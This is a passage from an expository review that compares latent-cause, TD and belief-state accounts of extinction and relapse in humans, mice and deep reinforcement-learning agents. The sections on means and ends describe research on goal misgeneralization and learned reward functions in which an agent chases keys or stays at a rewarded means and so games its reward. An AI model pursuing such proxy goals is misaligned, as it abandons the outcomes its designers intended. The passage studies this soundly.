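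Suppose a learner knows two states, one in which a cue brings a reward of 1 and one in which it brings nothing. With the settings used, the learner assumes a 2.5% chance that the state changes between trials and expects its reward predictions to be off by about 0.5. If it starts out certain of the rewarded state and the reward stops, its belief in that state falls to 84%, 39% and 8% over three trials. After long extinction, two rewards raise that belief from less than 1% to 64%, so the model can relearn quickly without a change of place.

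Its account of context is less convincing. When the surroundings change, the learner treats all known states as equally likely, whichever context it enters. With the two states above, it expects 0.5 after any move, so ABA, ABC and AAB renewal should be equally strong. But in experiments, AAB renewal is usually the weakest.

Cochran and Cisler simulated 11 learning effects, including renewal and spontaneous recovery, with one fixed set of parameters for each model. Their own model reproduced all 11, and none of the five rivals reproduced more than four. They gave the rivals the context as an additional cue, so the comparison did not put error correction at a disadvantage on that count. However, their Rescorla-Wagner model had no floor at zero, and Paskewitz and colleagues later found that such a floor was necessary to protect the originally learned value.

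Parameter choices also affected the score. For the 2017 latent-cause model, Cochran and Cisler used an outcome variance of 0.4 (a standard deviation of 0.63). With so much expected variation, the model assigned training and extinction to the same cause. Cochran and Cisler acknowledge that other parameters might have reproduced more effects.

These simulations concern group effects and do not show that any individual learns this way. Cochran and Cisler propose a more direct test. A learner whose belief is split evenly between two states should learn about each half as fast as it would if it were certain.

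### People who keep the old fear

Gershman and Hartley (2015), in *Individual differences in learning predict the return of fear*, looked for individual differences in a fear-conditioning experiment. They measured fear by skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and found that spontaneous recovery the day after extinction varied widely between participants. In their model, a person with a concentration parameter c of 0 attributes everything to one cause and unlearns the fear, while one with c above 0 can form a separate memory of extinction.

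Fear returned more in participants whose responses more strongly supported a c above 0. Gershman and Hartley predicted this recovery using responses from training and extinction, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data that include the relapse test.

An error-correcting learner could produce a similar link. If the tone and the chamber each have a learning rate of 0.1, the expected shock falls to 0.33 after five tones without shock, and the tone eventually keeps half its value. If the chamber's rate is 0.3, the expected shock falls to 0.08 over the same five tones, and the tone eventually keeps three quarters of its value. People who learn quickly about their surroundings would therefore lose their fear faster and relapse more, without inferring any causes. To rule this out, researchers would need to fit a model with a safety signal to the same participants' data.

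Norbury, Brinkman and colleagues (2021), in *Latent cause inference during extinction learning in trauma-exposed individuals*, fitted a latent-cause model to data from 56 people with varying degrees of post-traumatic stress. People who relived their trauma more severely were less likely to infer a new cause during extinction. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, note that this seems to conflict with the earlier result if reliving a trauma is a form of returning fear. They suggest that symptoms may also depend on which memory a person tends to retrieve.

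The two findings may also concern different stages. In the 2010 model, a learner with c = 0 loses its fear slowly, even in a new chamber. A low c could therefore make fear last longer during extinction, while a high c makes relapse more likely once the fear has gone.

Berwian and colleagues describe a third fit, to a task in which a stimulus preceded a scream on half the trials. Fear returned over time in some participants but not in others. In this fit, the difference seemed to depend on how selectively participants retained memories of the bad events. Different versions of the latent-cause model thus explain variation in relapse through different parameters.

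Some evidence suggests that the tendency to relapse is stable. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* describes a study in which participants repeated the procedure three times at 12-week intervals, and their recovery correlated across repetitions. The choice of measure may matter just as much. In *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, a 2025 study of 112 people, recovery was strong in participants' expectations of the unpleasant outcome, weaker in rated fear and startle responses, and undetectable in skin conductance. A model fitted to skin conductance might have classified many of these people as having unlearned the fear.

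### Asking people which cause they inferred

Fear responses are only indirect evidence of the causes a subject has inferred. In *The Ubiquity of Time in Latent-cause Inference*, Mirea, Shin and colleagues asked people directly to name the cause of each observation. Participants saw drawings of "microbes" whose spikes varied in number and length, and assigned each microbe to an old strain or a new one. They could create as many strains as they wanted and received no feedback in the main blocks.

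The analysis covered 972 people and compared four latent-cause models. One used the standard Chinese restaurant process, which counts all earlier observations equally. In the "decay" model, old observations lose weight exponentially, and in the "sticky" model, the most recent cause gets a fixed bonus. In the "persistent" model, the last cause has a fixed probability of continuing, and otherwise the standard rule applies. The fits were scored by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models:

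| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 755.3 |
| Decay | 525.6 |
| Sticky | 521.4 |
| Persistent | 510.9 |

For all but one participant, the best-fitting model was one of the three that used time. The margins between these three were small, and the persistent model was best for only 465 people (48%).

This is good evidence that people use time when they group observations, but the instructions encouraged them to do so. Mirea and colleagues told participants that one strain dominates at a time and that older strains occasionally reappear. None of the models used the power-law weighting that produces spontaneous recovery in the 2017 model. The comparison also included no error-correcting model, so it shows which kind of inference fits this task best but not whether people make such inferences during extinction.

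Participants recognized the first new strain in a block 83% of the time, the second 66% and the third 50%, although new strains did not become rarer. This decline directly supports the standard rule's prediction that a new cause becomes less likely as observations accumulate, but fatigue or a reluctance to add labels could also have caused it.

### Can a short session reveal the parameters?

Researchers check whether fitted parameters are meaningful by simulating data with known values and testing whether the fitting procedure recovers them. In the microbe task, the recovered values correlated with the true ones at 0.96 or higher for all three parameters of the persistent model. Estimates from real participants on different days correlated less strongly, at 0.55 to 0.66, though each of these estimates used only two blocks.

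The task was well suited to this because each participant completed eight main blocks of about 70 trials and named a cause on every trial. An extinction experiment may have only a few dozen trials and no record of the inferred cause, so different learners can look alike. In the earlier Bayesian example, the rat's probability of being in the old situation fell from 0.80 to 0.29 to 0.04 over two tones without shock. If shock is certain in the old situation, its expectation of shock falls in the same way. A learner that simply unlearned with α = 0.64 would go from 0.80 to 0.29 to 0.10. Ordinary variation in freezing could easily hide this difference, even though the first learner has kept the old value and the second has lost most of it.

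A relapse test separates them much better but provides only a few trials per individual. Parameters fitted to extinction alone may therefore be poorly determined even when the model describes the learner correctly.

### Ten parameters for each mouse

Huang, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*. They studied 98 mice, aged 6 or 12 months, half of them with mutations that cause the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease. The mice heard three tones with shock, then 31 without, including two test tones. Three days later, they received a shock alone, and the next day they heard one more tone, all in the same chamber.

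Fear returned in every group. Huang and colleagues report weaker reinstatement in the Alzheimer's mice based on a comparison of the final test with the test after training. The Alzheimer's mice froze less at the final test than after training, whereas control mice froze about equally in both. But Alzheimer's and control mice did not differ detectably in freezing at the final test. The Alzheimer's mice had frozen more than controls after training, so their reinstatement index would have been lower even if the same amount of fear had returned.

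Huang and colleagues fitted the ten parameters of a latent-cause model to each mouse's 36 trials. They show estimates for 65 mice, including only 12 of the 25 young Alzheimer's mice. Their procedure excluded mice whose responses the model could not match closely enough, so the comparison may be missing mice that learned in some other way.

Among the mice with parameter estimates, c was lower in the Alzheimer's mice at both ages. The older Alzheimer's mice also expected less variation in the cues, which makes a learner quick to treat a slightly different observation as new. Huang and colleagues conclude that these mice wrongly merge some experiences and wrongly separate others. c correlated with the reinstatement index, but it was estimated from the same trials used to calculate the index, so this was not a prediction of relapse like Gershman and Hartley's.

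In the fits to each group's median response, the model surprisingly attributed extinction in the younger mice to the causes inferred in training and lowered those causes' values, which is mostly unlearning. It inferred new causes during extinction only in the older mice. The fitted outcome variances, between 1.5 and 2.9, were so large that a missing shock multiplied the odds of a new cause over the old one by at most 1.4, even for a mouse that fully expected the shock. In the example used earlier for the 2017 model, the factor was 260.

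The fitted model also explained reinstatement partly through the chamber. In the young Alzheimer's mice, the shock raised the chamber's value, which accounted for most of the returning fear. This resembles the safety-signal account, in which shocks alone cancel the chamber's negative value. However, all groups froze more during the final tone than just before it, so fear of the chamber cannot explain the whole response.

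Huang and colleagues report that the latent-cause model explained their data better than the alternatives they tried, but acknowledge that other parameter values might fit equally well. Two weeks after the first task, many of the same mice learned to find an escape hole in a maze, and the researchers then moved the hole. Control mice more often checked both the old and new locations, as if they remembered both, but the memory measures from the two tasks did not correlate across individuals. If the fits captured a general tendency to form separate memories, these measures should show some correlation.

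### TD learning over a distribution of states

Recordings from dopamine neurons offer a way to look for inference without relying on freezing or sweating. They require a version of TD learning in which the learner is unsure of its state. In belief-state TD learning, the learner predicts the average of the states' values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(b) = Σ b(s)w(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and w(s) is the value stored for it. The prediction error has the usual form, with b′ as the distribution after the next observation:

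δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b)

The learner then changes each state's value in proportion to its probability:

w(s) ← w(s) + αb(s)δ

If the learner is certain of its state, the update is ordinary TD learning. If it assigns one state a probability of 80% and another 20%, the error changes the first state's value four times as much as the second's. All states share one error, whereas each cause in the 2017 latent-cause model has its own.

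### What dopamine neurons respond to

Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, trained mice in a task with two hidden states, one with small rewards and one with large rewards. They then occasionally gave rewards of intermediate size. Suppose the two states give 1 and 10 drops of water, the mouse initially considers them equally likely, and it expects rewards to vary with a standard deviation of 2. The experimenter gives a reward of a new size twice in a row. On the second occasion, the errors should be:

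| Drops | Error with inferred states | Error with one average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −4.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 8 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | +4.5 |

A mouse that infers states treats four drops as a small reward that is larger than expected, and six drops as a large reward that is smaller than expected. Its prediction error therefore rises, falls and rises again as reward size increases. In a learner with one average value, the error only rises with reward size, and learning from the first reward would shrink the errors without changing their order. As belief-state learning predicts, the dopamine responses did not rise steadily with reward size. The size of the responses also predicted changes in the mice's behaviour.

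In *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017) varied the delay between an odour and a reward. The reward always came in one task and came on 90% of trials in the other. Rewards that came after longer delays produced smaller dopamine responses when the reward was certain and larger ones when it was uncertain.

This reversal makes sense if the mouse is estimating whether a reward is still coming. Suppose the reward is equally likely to arrive at any of five moments. If the reward is guaranteed, a mouse that has waited through the first four knows it will come at the fifth. If the reward comes on only 90% of trials, the probability that it will still come has fallen to 64% by then, so its arrival is more surprising. A learner that keeps one value for each moment after the odour, and keeps counting even after the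 reward has come, would not show this reversal.

But a mouse could show the reversal without calculating probabilities. If a TD learner stops counting time once the reward arrives, it reaches each later moment only on trials when no reward has come yet, so it learns the correct average for each moment directly. Starkweather and colleagues' results therefore show that the dopamine signal depends on more than elapsed time, but the results with intermediate rewards are better evidence that mice infer hidden states.

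Mirea and colleagues cite evidence from human brain imaging that the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, represents the posterior over latent causes. Cochran and Cisler point out that such scans are too slow to distinguish a graded belief from rapid switching between definite ones.

Researchers also dispute whether dopamine carries a TD error at all. Jeong and colleagues interpret their extinction experiments through retrospective learning, in which an animal looks back from a reward to the events that preceded it, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, argue for TD learning instead. They gave mice additional rewards between trials. When no cue preceded these rewards, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it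 weakened. When a different cue preceded them, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. A TD model could explain these results if it had suitable states for the time between trials, but the retrospective model could not.

### From state inference to extinction

Neither of the hidden-state experiments tested extinction, and a dopamine dip at a missing reward would not by itself show whether an animal had inferred a new situation or unlearned the old value. A belief-state learner might start with an 80% probability of the old situation, worth 1, and a 20% probability of a new one, worth 0. With α = 0.1 and the probabilities used above, the first three missing rewards would produce errors of −0.80, −0.26 and almost 0, and the value of the old situation would end at 0.93. Plain TD learning with α = 0.7 would also produce errors that shrink rapidly (−1, −0.30 and −0.09), but it would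 reduce the value almost to zero. The inhibition at the cue that Pan and colleagues recorded in 2008 suggests new learning but does not show whether the animal had inferred a new situation.

Huang and colleagues cite a mouse study in which blocking dopamine signals from the midbrain to part of the prefrontal cortex, during a shock given alone after extinction, reduced reinstatement. In another study, blocking signals carried by another transmitter, glutamate, from the same midbrain area to the hippocampus had a similar effect. An animal could need these signals either to infer that the old situation has returned or to raise the value of the chamber. Huang and colleagues suggest that dopamine signals to the hippocampus help compute the probability of each cause, but note that nobody has yet shown how the brain implements the latent-cause model.

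Babayan and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this directly. After training with ten drops of water and then extinction, an experimenter would follow the cue with one reward of varying size and record dopamine when the cue next appeared. If a mouse had given the old situation a 4% probability before this reward, and expected rewards to vary as in the table, it would then expect almost nothing after four drops, 3.4 drops after six and 9.9 after eight. A learner whose cue value had fallen to zero would expect only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 drops at α = 0.1. A sharp jump in the dopamine response to the cue as the reward size increased would be evidence that the mouse had inferred the return of the old situation and kept its value.

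## What each account predicts for an artificial agent when the payoff ends

An experimenter who builds an artificial agent knows its update rule and can read its stored values directly instead of inferring them from freezing or dopamine. Suppose the agent learns a game in setting A, a maze with red walls. It finds a key, carries it to a door and opens the door, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The key itself brings no reward. The agent then moves to setting B, a maze with blue walls, where the door still opens but gives no reward. After 22 unrewarded visits to the door, the agent returns to A.

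The value of a key is the value of holding it at the door, one step before the payoff. The agent makes all 22 visits regardless of the payoff it predicts, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. The table gives this value at a test after those visits, before the agent observes whether the door gives a payoff. Setting C is a maze the agent has never seen.

| Setting at the test | TD without context | TD with context features | Latent-cause learner |
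|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

### Where the numbers come from

The agent without context has one state for holding a key, whatever the color of the walls. That state's value was 1 after long training, and each of the 22 failures removes a tenth of its remaining value.

The agent with context features adds two weights, one for the key (initially 1) and one for the setting (initially 0), which change at the same rate. Each failure lowers both, so the key's weight ends at 0.50 and B's at −0.50. The key's weight would fall further if the agent could predict negative rewards and also spent idle time in B.

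The last column uses the 2010 latent-cause model with 20 rewarded visits in A, three possible settings and c = 0.1. By the end of extinction, the agent attributes the visits in B to a second cause. When it returns to A, it gives the old cause a posterior probability of 95%. That cause still predicts a payoff of 0.95, so the key is worth 0.91.

This figure assumes that the agent can reinterpret its early experience in B. At first it attributes most of the failures there to the old cause, and the evidence favors a new one only later. If the agent instead lowers the old value on each visit in proportion to the old cause's posterior probability and never reverses those updates, a starting value of 1 falls to 0.74 before the new cause takes over. The key is then worth only 0.71 in A.

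### What changes the answer

The results for TD learning with and without context features differ because a different share of what the agent learns in B carries over to A. If s is that share, the key's value in A is

V(A) = 1 − s(1 − V(B))

If the agent doesn't represent context, s is 1, and it unlearns as much in A as in B. With one feature for the key and one for the setting, s is 0.5. A neural network has no fixed list of features, so s depends on how similarly the network responds to the two mazes. When the key's value in B reaches zero, its value in A is 0.10 if s is 0.9 and 0.80 if s is 0.2. Training can also change s, because a network that has to predict different payoffs in red and blue mazes must learn to tell them apart.

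The agent may also stop visiting the door. Suppose fetching a key carries a penalty of 0.3. The agent without context features gives up after 12 failures, when the key's value has fallen to 0.28. Back in A, it does not fetch keys even if the door there still gives the full reward, and only exploration can correct this mistake. The agent with context features gives up after six failures in B, but the key's weight is still 0.63, which exceeds the penalty, so it fetches keys again in A.

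Steps further from the reward keep more of their value, as in the two-step chain. After 22 failures, the agent without context still assigns a value of 0.34 to seeing a key one step before picking it up.

Many artificial agents also use experience replay, storing past steps and training on random samples of them. If the agent without context samples uniformly from 200 rewarded and 22 unrewarded visits, the key's value settles around 200/222, or 0.90, and the agent will keep fetching keys in B as well as in A.

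Replay has a different effect on the agent with context features. Samples from A keep correcting any loss there, so the errors stop only when the agent expects 1 in A and 0 in B. It does so with weights of 0.67 for the key, 0.33 for A and −0.67 for B. The agent has inferred no causes, but it now gives the key its full value in A, which is more than the latent-cause learner gives it. The key keeps that value only while the old visits to A remain in memory. Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, found that simulated agents showed ABA renewal with a large replay memory but not with a small one.

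### Frozen weights

Developers often stop updating an agent's weights after training. The agent then cannot unlearn its cached values, however many times the door yields no reward. If it responds only to what it currently sees, it assigns the key the same value after 22,000 failures as after none.

An agent that remembers recent observations can still change its behavior. This memory might be the internal activity of a recurrent network or the text in a language model's context window, which holds what the model can process at once. Past failures are then part of the input, so the agent can use them to infer which situation it is in.

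Suppose an agent was trained on some doors that never give a reward and others that give one 90% of the time, and it starts out 80% confident that a door is the rewarding kind. After two failures, the reward it expects falls from 0.72 to 0.03, although no weight has changed, much as the rat's expectation of shock fell in the earlier Bayesian example. If someone then clears the agent's memory, the expected reward returns to 0.72, and the agent relapses without a change of place or a new reward.

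This kind of inference depends on training. If every door an agent met in training gave a reward, the agent had no reason to learn what a failure means and may carry on as before. A frozen agent can also be drawn to keys for reasons unrelated to past rewards in the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model in a maze with a key but no door picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

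### Why the agent still wants the key

An agent that heads for a key on its return to A may have a stale value, one it has not yet corrected. The value of 0.10 that remains without context is stale if no door gives a reward any more, and further failures would remove it.

The agent may instead believe, correctly, that keys lead to reward in some situations. Nothing in B showed that the doors in A had stopped giving reward, so an agent that expects 0.91 in A may be right. If the doors in A have stopped too, failures there are evidence against the belief, though it may change slowly. In the 2010 model, the old cause still predicts a payoff of 0.48 if the agent attributes 22 failures in A to it.

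Alternatively, the agent may value the key for its own sake, and then no evidence about doors would change that value. The key is an intrinsic goal only in this case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the distinction in a similar game, where a mouse collects chests and needs a key for each. If the goal is to collect chests, keys have only instrumental value.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) expresses the same distinction mathematically. The reward function represents an agent's terminal goals, the things it pursues as ends. A means may carry zero or even negative reward and still have high value because it leads to later reward.

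By this definition, neither TD learning nor latent-cause inference turns a key into an intrinsic goal. In TD learning, the key's value moves towards the reward for the key plus the value of the next state. If both are zero, prediction errors continue until the key's value is zero too. With context features, the key's weight can stay at 0.50 while the agent remains in B, but failures in any new setting would lower it. A latent-cause learner keeps separate values for separate situations, and each still depends on the payoff the agent has found there.

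### How a means can acquire its own reward

The key can also become an end in itself if it becomes part of the reward function. Designers sometimes do this deliberately, giving small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues show that it can also happen by accident when an agent learns its reward function from human choices.

In a common method, people compare short clips of behavior, and the clip they prefer is treated as the one with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone watching the key game might prefer a clip in which the agent picks up a key because the key will open the door. The method then treats the key itself as rewarding.

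Marklund and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. This happens when people compare single steps from the same starting state and take full account of future value, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited. An agent trained on this reward function receives a reward for each key, whether or not the door yields anything. After 22 failures in B, picking up a key still brings exactly the reward the agent expected, so no prediction error lowers the key's value.

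Even a small reward for the means can be harmful. Another example from Marklund and colleagues has a neutral state where the agent must wait a long time, a means with a reward of −1 and an end with a large reward. Suppose the end is worth 20 and each round includes 100 steps of waiting. A full round earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. If the learned reward function gives the means +1 instead of −1, the agent can collect 1 a step by staying at the means, compared with 0.21 for completing rounds. It therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 a step, the lowest possible. The proof covers only this simple environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever a valuable end is hard to revisit and a costly means is easy to revisit.

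### Values that resist evidence

Someone might object that a value can resist evidence without a reward of its own, and that an agent with such a value effectively has an intrinsic goal. A latent-cause learner seems to be an example, because it can attribute every failure to a different situation. Pisupati, Berwian and colleagues (2023), in *Human Inductive Biases for Aversive Continual Learning*, simulated learners that preserved an old fear in this way. The learners strongly expected bad outcomes from the start, so they inferred new, safe situations instead of revising their estimate of the dangerous one.

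But each time the agent attributes a failure to an unrewarded situation, it raises the probability it assigns to that situation at the next door. If doors fail everywhere, the agent comes to expect failure everywhere and stops fetching keys, even though its memory of rewarded doors is intact. It is then hard to describe the stored value as a goal, because it no longer influences what the agent does.

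Frozen agents are a harder case because no evidence changes their weights. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent went out of its way for keys it could not use, and describes the agent as having learned the objective of collecting keys. This description may predict such an agent's behavior as well as one in terms of cached values.

Still, freezing preserves everything the agent has learned, including its route to the door, so the resistance is not specific to keys. When training resumes with doors that never give a reward, the key's value falls with each visit if it is only cached, but stays up if the key itself is rewarded. The objection therefore holds for the behavior of an agent that will never learn again, but it does not show that TD learning or latent-cause inference creates intrinsic goals. A large network might also learn during training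 to plan towards keys as ends, but neither model describes that further mechanism.

### Tests that separate the accounts

The accounts predict different behavior in at least three tests. The last column of the table is for an agent whose reward function includes the key.

| Test | TD without context | TD with context features | Latent-cause learner | Reward for the key itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
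| After extinction in B, offer keys in A and in C | Little interest in either | Equal interest in both | More interest in A | Full interest in both |
| Let the door in B pay again | Little faster than a new agent | Little or no faster than a new agent | Fast if recent visits count more | Interest never fell |
| Remove the payoff gradually instead of abruptly, in one setting | More value left | More value left | Less value left | No effect |

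Artificial agents are easier to test than animals because an experimenter can save a copy after extinction and start every test from the same point. If a copy with frozen weights still changes its behavior over several visits, it must be inferring something from recent observations.

The comparison between A and C shows how far the agent relies on the cues present in training. Interpreting it requires knowing whether the agent uses replay, because replay can make an agent with context features prefer A too. The experimenter should also include a control object, such as a coin that never opened anything. If interest in the key and the coin rises equally, the agent may have returned to a general expectation of reward without remembering what the key did.

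Pisupati and colleagues found a similar difference in people. Their participants saw two faces, one followed by a scream half the time and the other never. After extinction and a 15-minute break, nine participants expected the scream more, but only after the face that used to predict it. Twelve expected it more after both faces, and 16 showed no comparable increase.

How quickly a behavior extinguishes can support the evidence from how quickly it returns. The nine participants who seemed to remember the old situation lost their expectation faster than the 16 who showed no recovery, and they also relearned it faster. Likewise, an agent that switches between situations should stop and resume faster than one that relies on slow unlearning. The human evidence is tentative because the groups were small and Pisupati and colleagues chose their simulation settings by hand.

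Suppose the payoff in A falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 over 22 visits. The agent stays in A throughout, because a move to B could itself lead a latent-cause agent to infer a new cause. The agent without context ends with a value of 0.37, compared with 0.10 after an abrupt loss, because it receives more reward during the gradual decline. In the 2017 latent-cause model, with the settings used earlier, the gradual schedule keeps errors small enough that the agent still attributes the visits to the old cause. Its old value therefore also falls to about 0.37. An abrupt loss would leave the old value almost unchanged, attached to a cause that could become active again.

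This test alone cannot distinguish the accounts, because the attention model of Paskewitz and colleagues also predicts less relapse after a gradual loss. Devaluing the reward, the usual test for cached values, cannot distinguish them alone either. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* reports that simulated agents that planned ahead still ignored devaluation after long training because of how they inferred their current state.

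The experimenter can detect a reward for the key itself by providing more keys than the agent can use. In the game from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, an agent that has a reward for keys behaves almost the same as one that has a reward only for chests when a level has three keys and ten chests. With ten keys and three chests, the agent that has a reward for keys makes long detours to collect them all. An agent with the same cached value for every key would also do this at first, so the experimenter has to leave learning on and see whether the detours stop.

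## Extinction and relapse in trained agents

The experiments most similar to the key-and-door game use mazes in which an agent learns to reach a rewarded place without having to collect a key. They show that a deep reinforcement-learning agent, which estimates values with a many-layered neural network, can return to an extinguished behavior much as rats do. They also show that this relapse depends on whether the agent keeps training on its old rewarded experiences.

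### Renewal from camera images

Walther and colleagues simulated a small robot in a T-shaped maze. Its panoramic camera produced an image 30 pixels wide and one pixel high. A network with four hidden layers of 64 units, trained by Q-learning, used each image to estimate the value of every possible move. Context A had red lights and Context B had white ones, and the robot received no other signal that the context had changed.

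The agent lost one point for each step and gained one for reaching the end of either arm. During training, it gained ten more at the end of the left arm. It had 300 trials in A with this bonus, then 300 in B and 300 more in A without it. For about 50 trials after the move to B, it kept choosing the left arm almost every time, and then its preference gradually faded. When it returned to A, it immediately chose the left arm more often again, although the bonus was no longer given there either.

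Walther and colleagues scored renewal as the proportional rise in left choices from the end of extinction to the start of the test. The agent scored 0.59. In the rat experiment they were modeling, untreated animals scored 1.08.

Avoidance came back in the same way. In a second maze, agents learned to walk around a zone where they lost 20 points. During extinction in B, the zone was harmless, and they learned to take the short route through it. Back in A, they avoided it again until they found it was harmless there too.

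The T-maze agent also showed ABC renewal under two mixtures of red and blue light. This renewal was weaker than renewal in A, and it was weakest under the mixture with less red. But both mixtures contained A's red light, so neither was as neutral as the third chamber in most animal experiments. A network that responds similarly to similar images would produce this pattern, and so would a latent-cause learner that treats red light as evidence for the training cause.

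### What replay does during extinction

These agents used experience replay, with a memory of their last 5,000 steps. When Walther and colleagues cut the memory to 150 steps, the agent learned the original task just as well, but it lost its preference faster in B and showed no renewal (a score of −0.14).

If a trip through the T-maze takes five steps, the large memory holds 1,000 trips, more than the 900 in the whole experiment, and the small one holds only the last 30. The agent with the large memory therefore kept training on rewarded trips in A throughout extinction, which helped preserve the old value.

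As in the key game, replay also keeps producing errors until the agent responds differently to the two contexts. At the end of extinction, about half of the agent's stored trips still come from A, so it has to learn to tell the lights apart to stop going left in B.

Walther and colleagues found this change inside the network. After training in A, its upper layers, which are closest to the values, hardly distinguished red images from white ones. After extinction, the two contexts were further apart in those layers than in the images themselves. This separation shrank during the final test, when neither context gave the bonus, and it never developed in agents with the small memory.

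Renewal in a trained agent is not evidence of latent-cause inference. This agent shows renewal but has no classifier and calculates no posterior. It is a TD learner that can perceive the context and replays old experience, a combination already shown to give a key its full value in A. The result looks like state splitting because the network comes to treat one maze as two situations once their payoffs differ.

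Walther and colleagues also ran the state-splitting model of Redish and colleagues in the T-maze, with numbered states instead of images. In some runs the model never extinguished its preference, and in the others the preference dropped on the first unrewarded trial. Walther and colleagues consider both patterns biologically implausible. The runs without extinction are the more serious failure. The sudden drop is weak evidence against the model, since rats in some laboratories press a lever less as soon as they change chambers.

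Renewal in the avoidance maze also depended on exploration. It was strongest when the agent stored more than 4,000 steps and made 25% to 35% of its moves at random. Agents that explored little kept taking the detour in B and rarely discovered that the zone was now harmless, so their avoidance never extinguished and they showed no renewal.

### A second maze, with and without replay

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, used a larger T-maze with 238 positions and more detailed images. The agent had 200 trials under white light with a reward in the left arm, then 200 under blue light without the reward. The preference for the left arm returned when the light was switched back to white. If the light stayed white throughout, there was no renewal.

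There was also none when the agent trained only on its last five trials, although it had learned the original task. In another version with full replay, the reward moved to the right arm under blue light and then back to the left under white light, where the agent immediately went left again.

Kappel and Cheng attribute renewal to remapping, a change in which units of the network respond to which places. Only about 6% of the units that responded to particular places did so in both contexts. But they also found renewal when the light in B was only slightly blue and activity in the two contexts largely overlapped, which weakens this explanation. They suspect a flaw in their measure of overlap, since a few units still differed strongly.

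The opposite case is harder to dismiss. Without replay, fully blue light still produced partly distinct activity in the two contexts, but no renewal. A network can apparently represent A differently from B and still have lost the value it learned in A, and an agent needs both the distinct representation and the retained value to relapse.

The two studies come from the same institute at Ruhr University Bochum and use the same type of agent. Neither tested AAB renewal, spontaneous recovery or reinstatement, or measured how quickly the old behavior would return if reward were restored in B. They are good evidence that a deep TD agent can show renewal, but they provide little evidence about other forms of relapse or about large models with different training.

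### When new learning overwrites the old

Walther and colleagues attribute the loss of the old behavior in agents with a small memory to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a neural network has learned. Because the upper layers hardly distinguish red light from white after training, most of what the agent learns in B also changes its values in A. Without replay, a deep network can therefore behave almost like the plain TD learner with no representation of context.

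Overwriting also occurs between cues. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) trained a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next, to predict the outcome that followed each of several cues. Learning one cue-outcome pair partly undid the others, especially when the stimuli had similar codes. The network needed about five presentations of each pair to reach 80% performance with two pairs, and had learned all 16 pairs accurately after about 32 presentations of each in a larger set.

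Yet the same model relearned an extinguished association faster than it had first learned it. Its learning rule corrects prediction errors and includes no latent causes, so fast relearning does not show that a trained network has recognized an earlier situation.

### Adapting with fixed weights

Replay affects an agent only while its weights are changing. An agent whose weights are frozen has to adapt through its memory of recent observations, and meta-reinforcement learning prepares it for this by training it on many related tasks. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes this as two loops. The outer loop adjusts the weights across tasks. In the inner loop, which is the only one that runs at test, the agent performs one task and adapts through its internal activity.

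During training in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, the agent's weights stay fixed for 500 trials at a time, so the agent cannot change them in response to individual rewards. It has to learn from those rewards through its activity, which carries the history of its choices and rewards. DeepMind likewise reported that most of the learning in its agents took place in the recurrent network.

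*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared meta-trained agents with the best possible Bayesian ones on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved almost identically to the optimal ones. A separate network could translate the internal state of one into that of the other, which suggests they kept track of similar information. In a bandit that either pays or does not, for example, an agent needs to track only the number of successes and failures for each option.

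The payoffs stayed fixed within each 20-step episode, so these tasks did not test extinction. Training only on fixed payoffs does not teach an agent that a reward can stop. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) studied sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one stayed constant for a while, then changed without warning. After training, recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, could predict these sequences with their weights fixed. One type of recurrent network matched the optimal Bayesian predictor over 10,000 sequences. Genewein and colleagues also proved that a model without memory cannot generally do this, however large it is.

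An example shows how much the training tasks could affect extinction. Suppose one agent has learned that payoffs never change. It considers every payoff rate equally likely at first, then sees 26 successes and two failures. Another agent is in a situation that pays 90% of the time and has learned that each visit carries a 5% chance of a change to a new, unknown rate. The payoff then stops. Ignoring the chance of a second change, optimal agents would expect:

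| Failures in a row | Training with fixed payoffs | Training with changing payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

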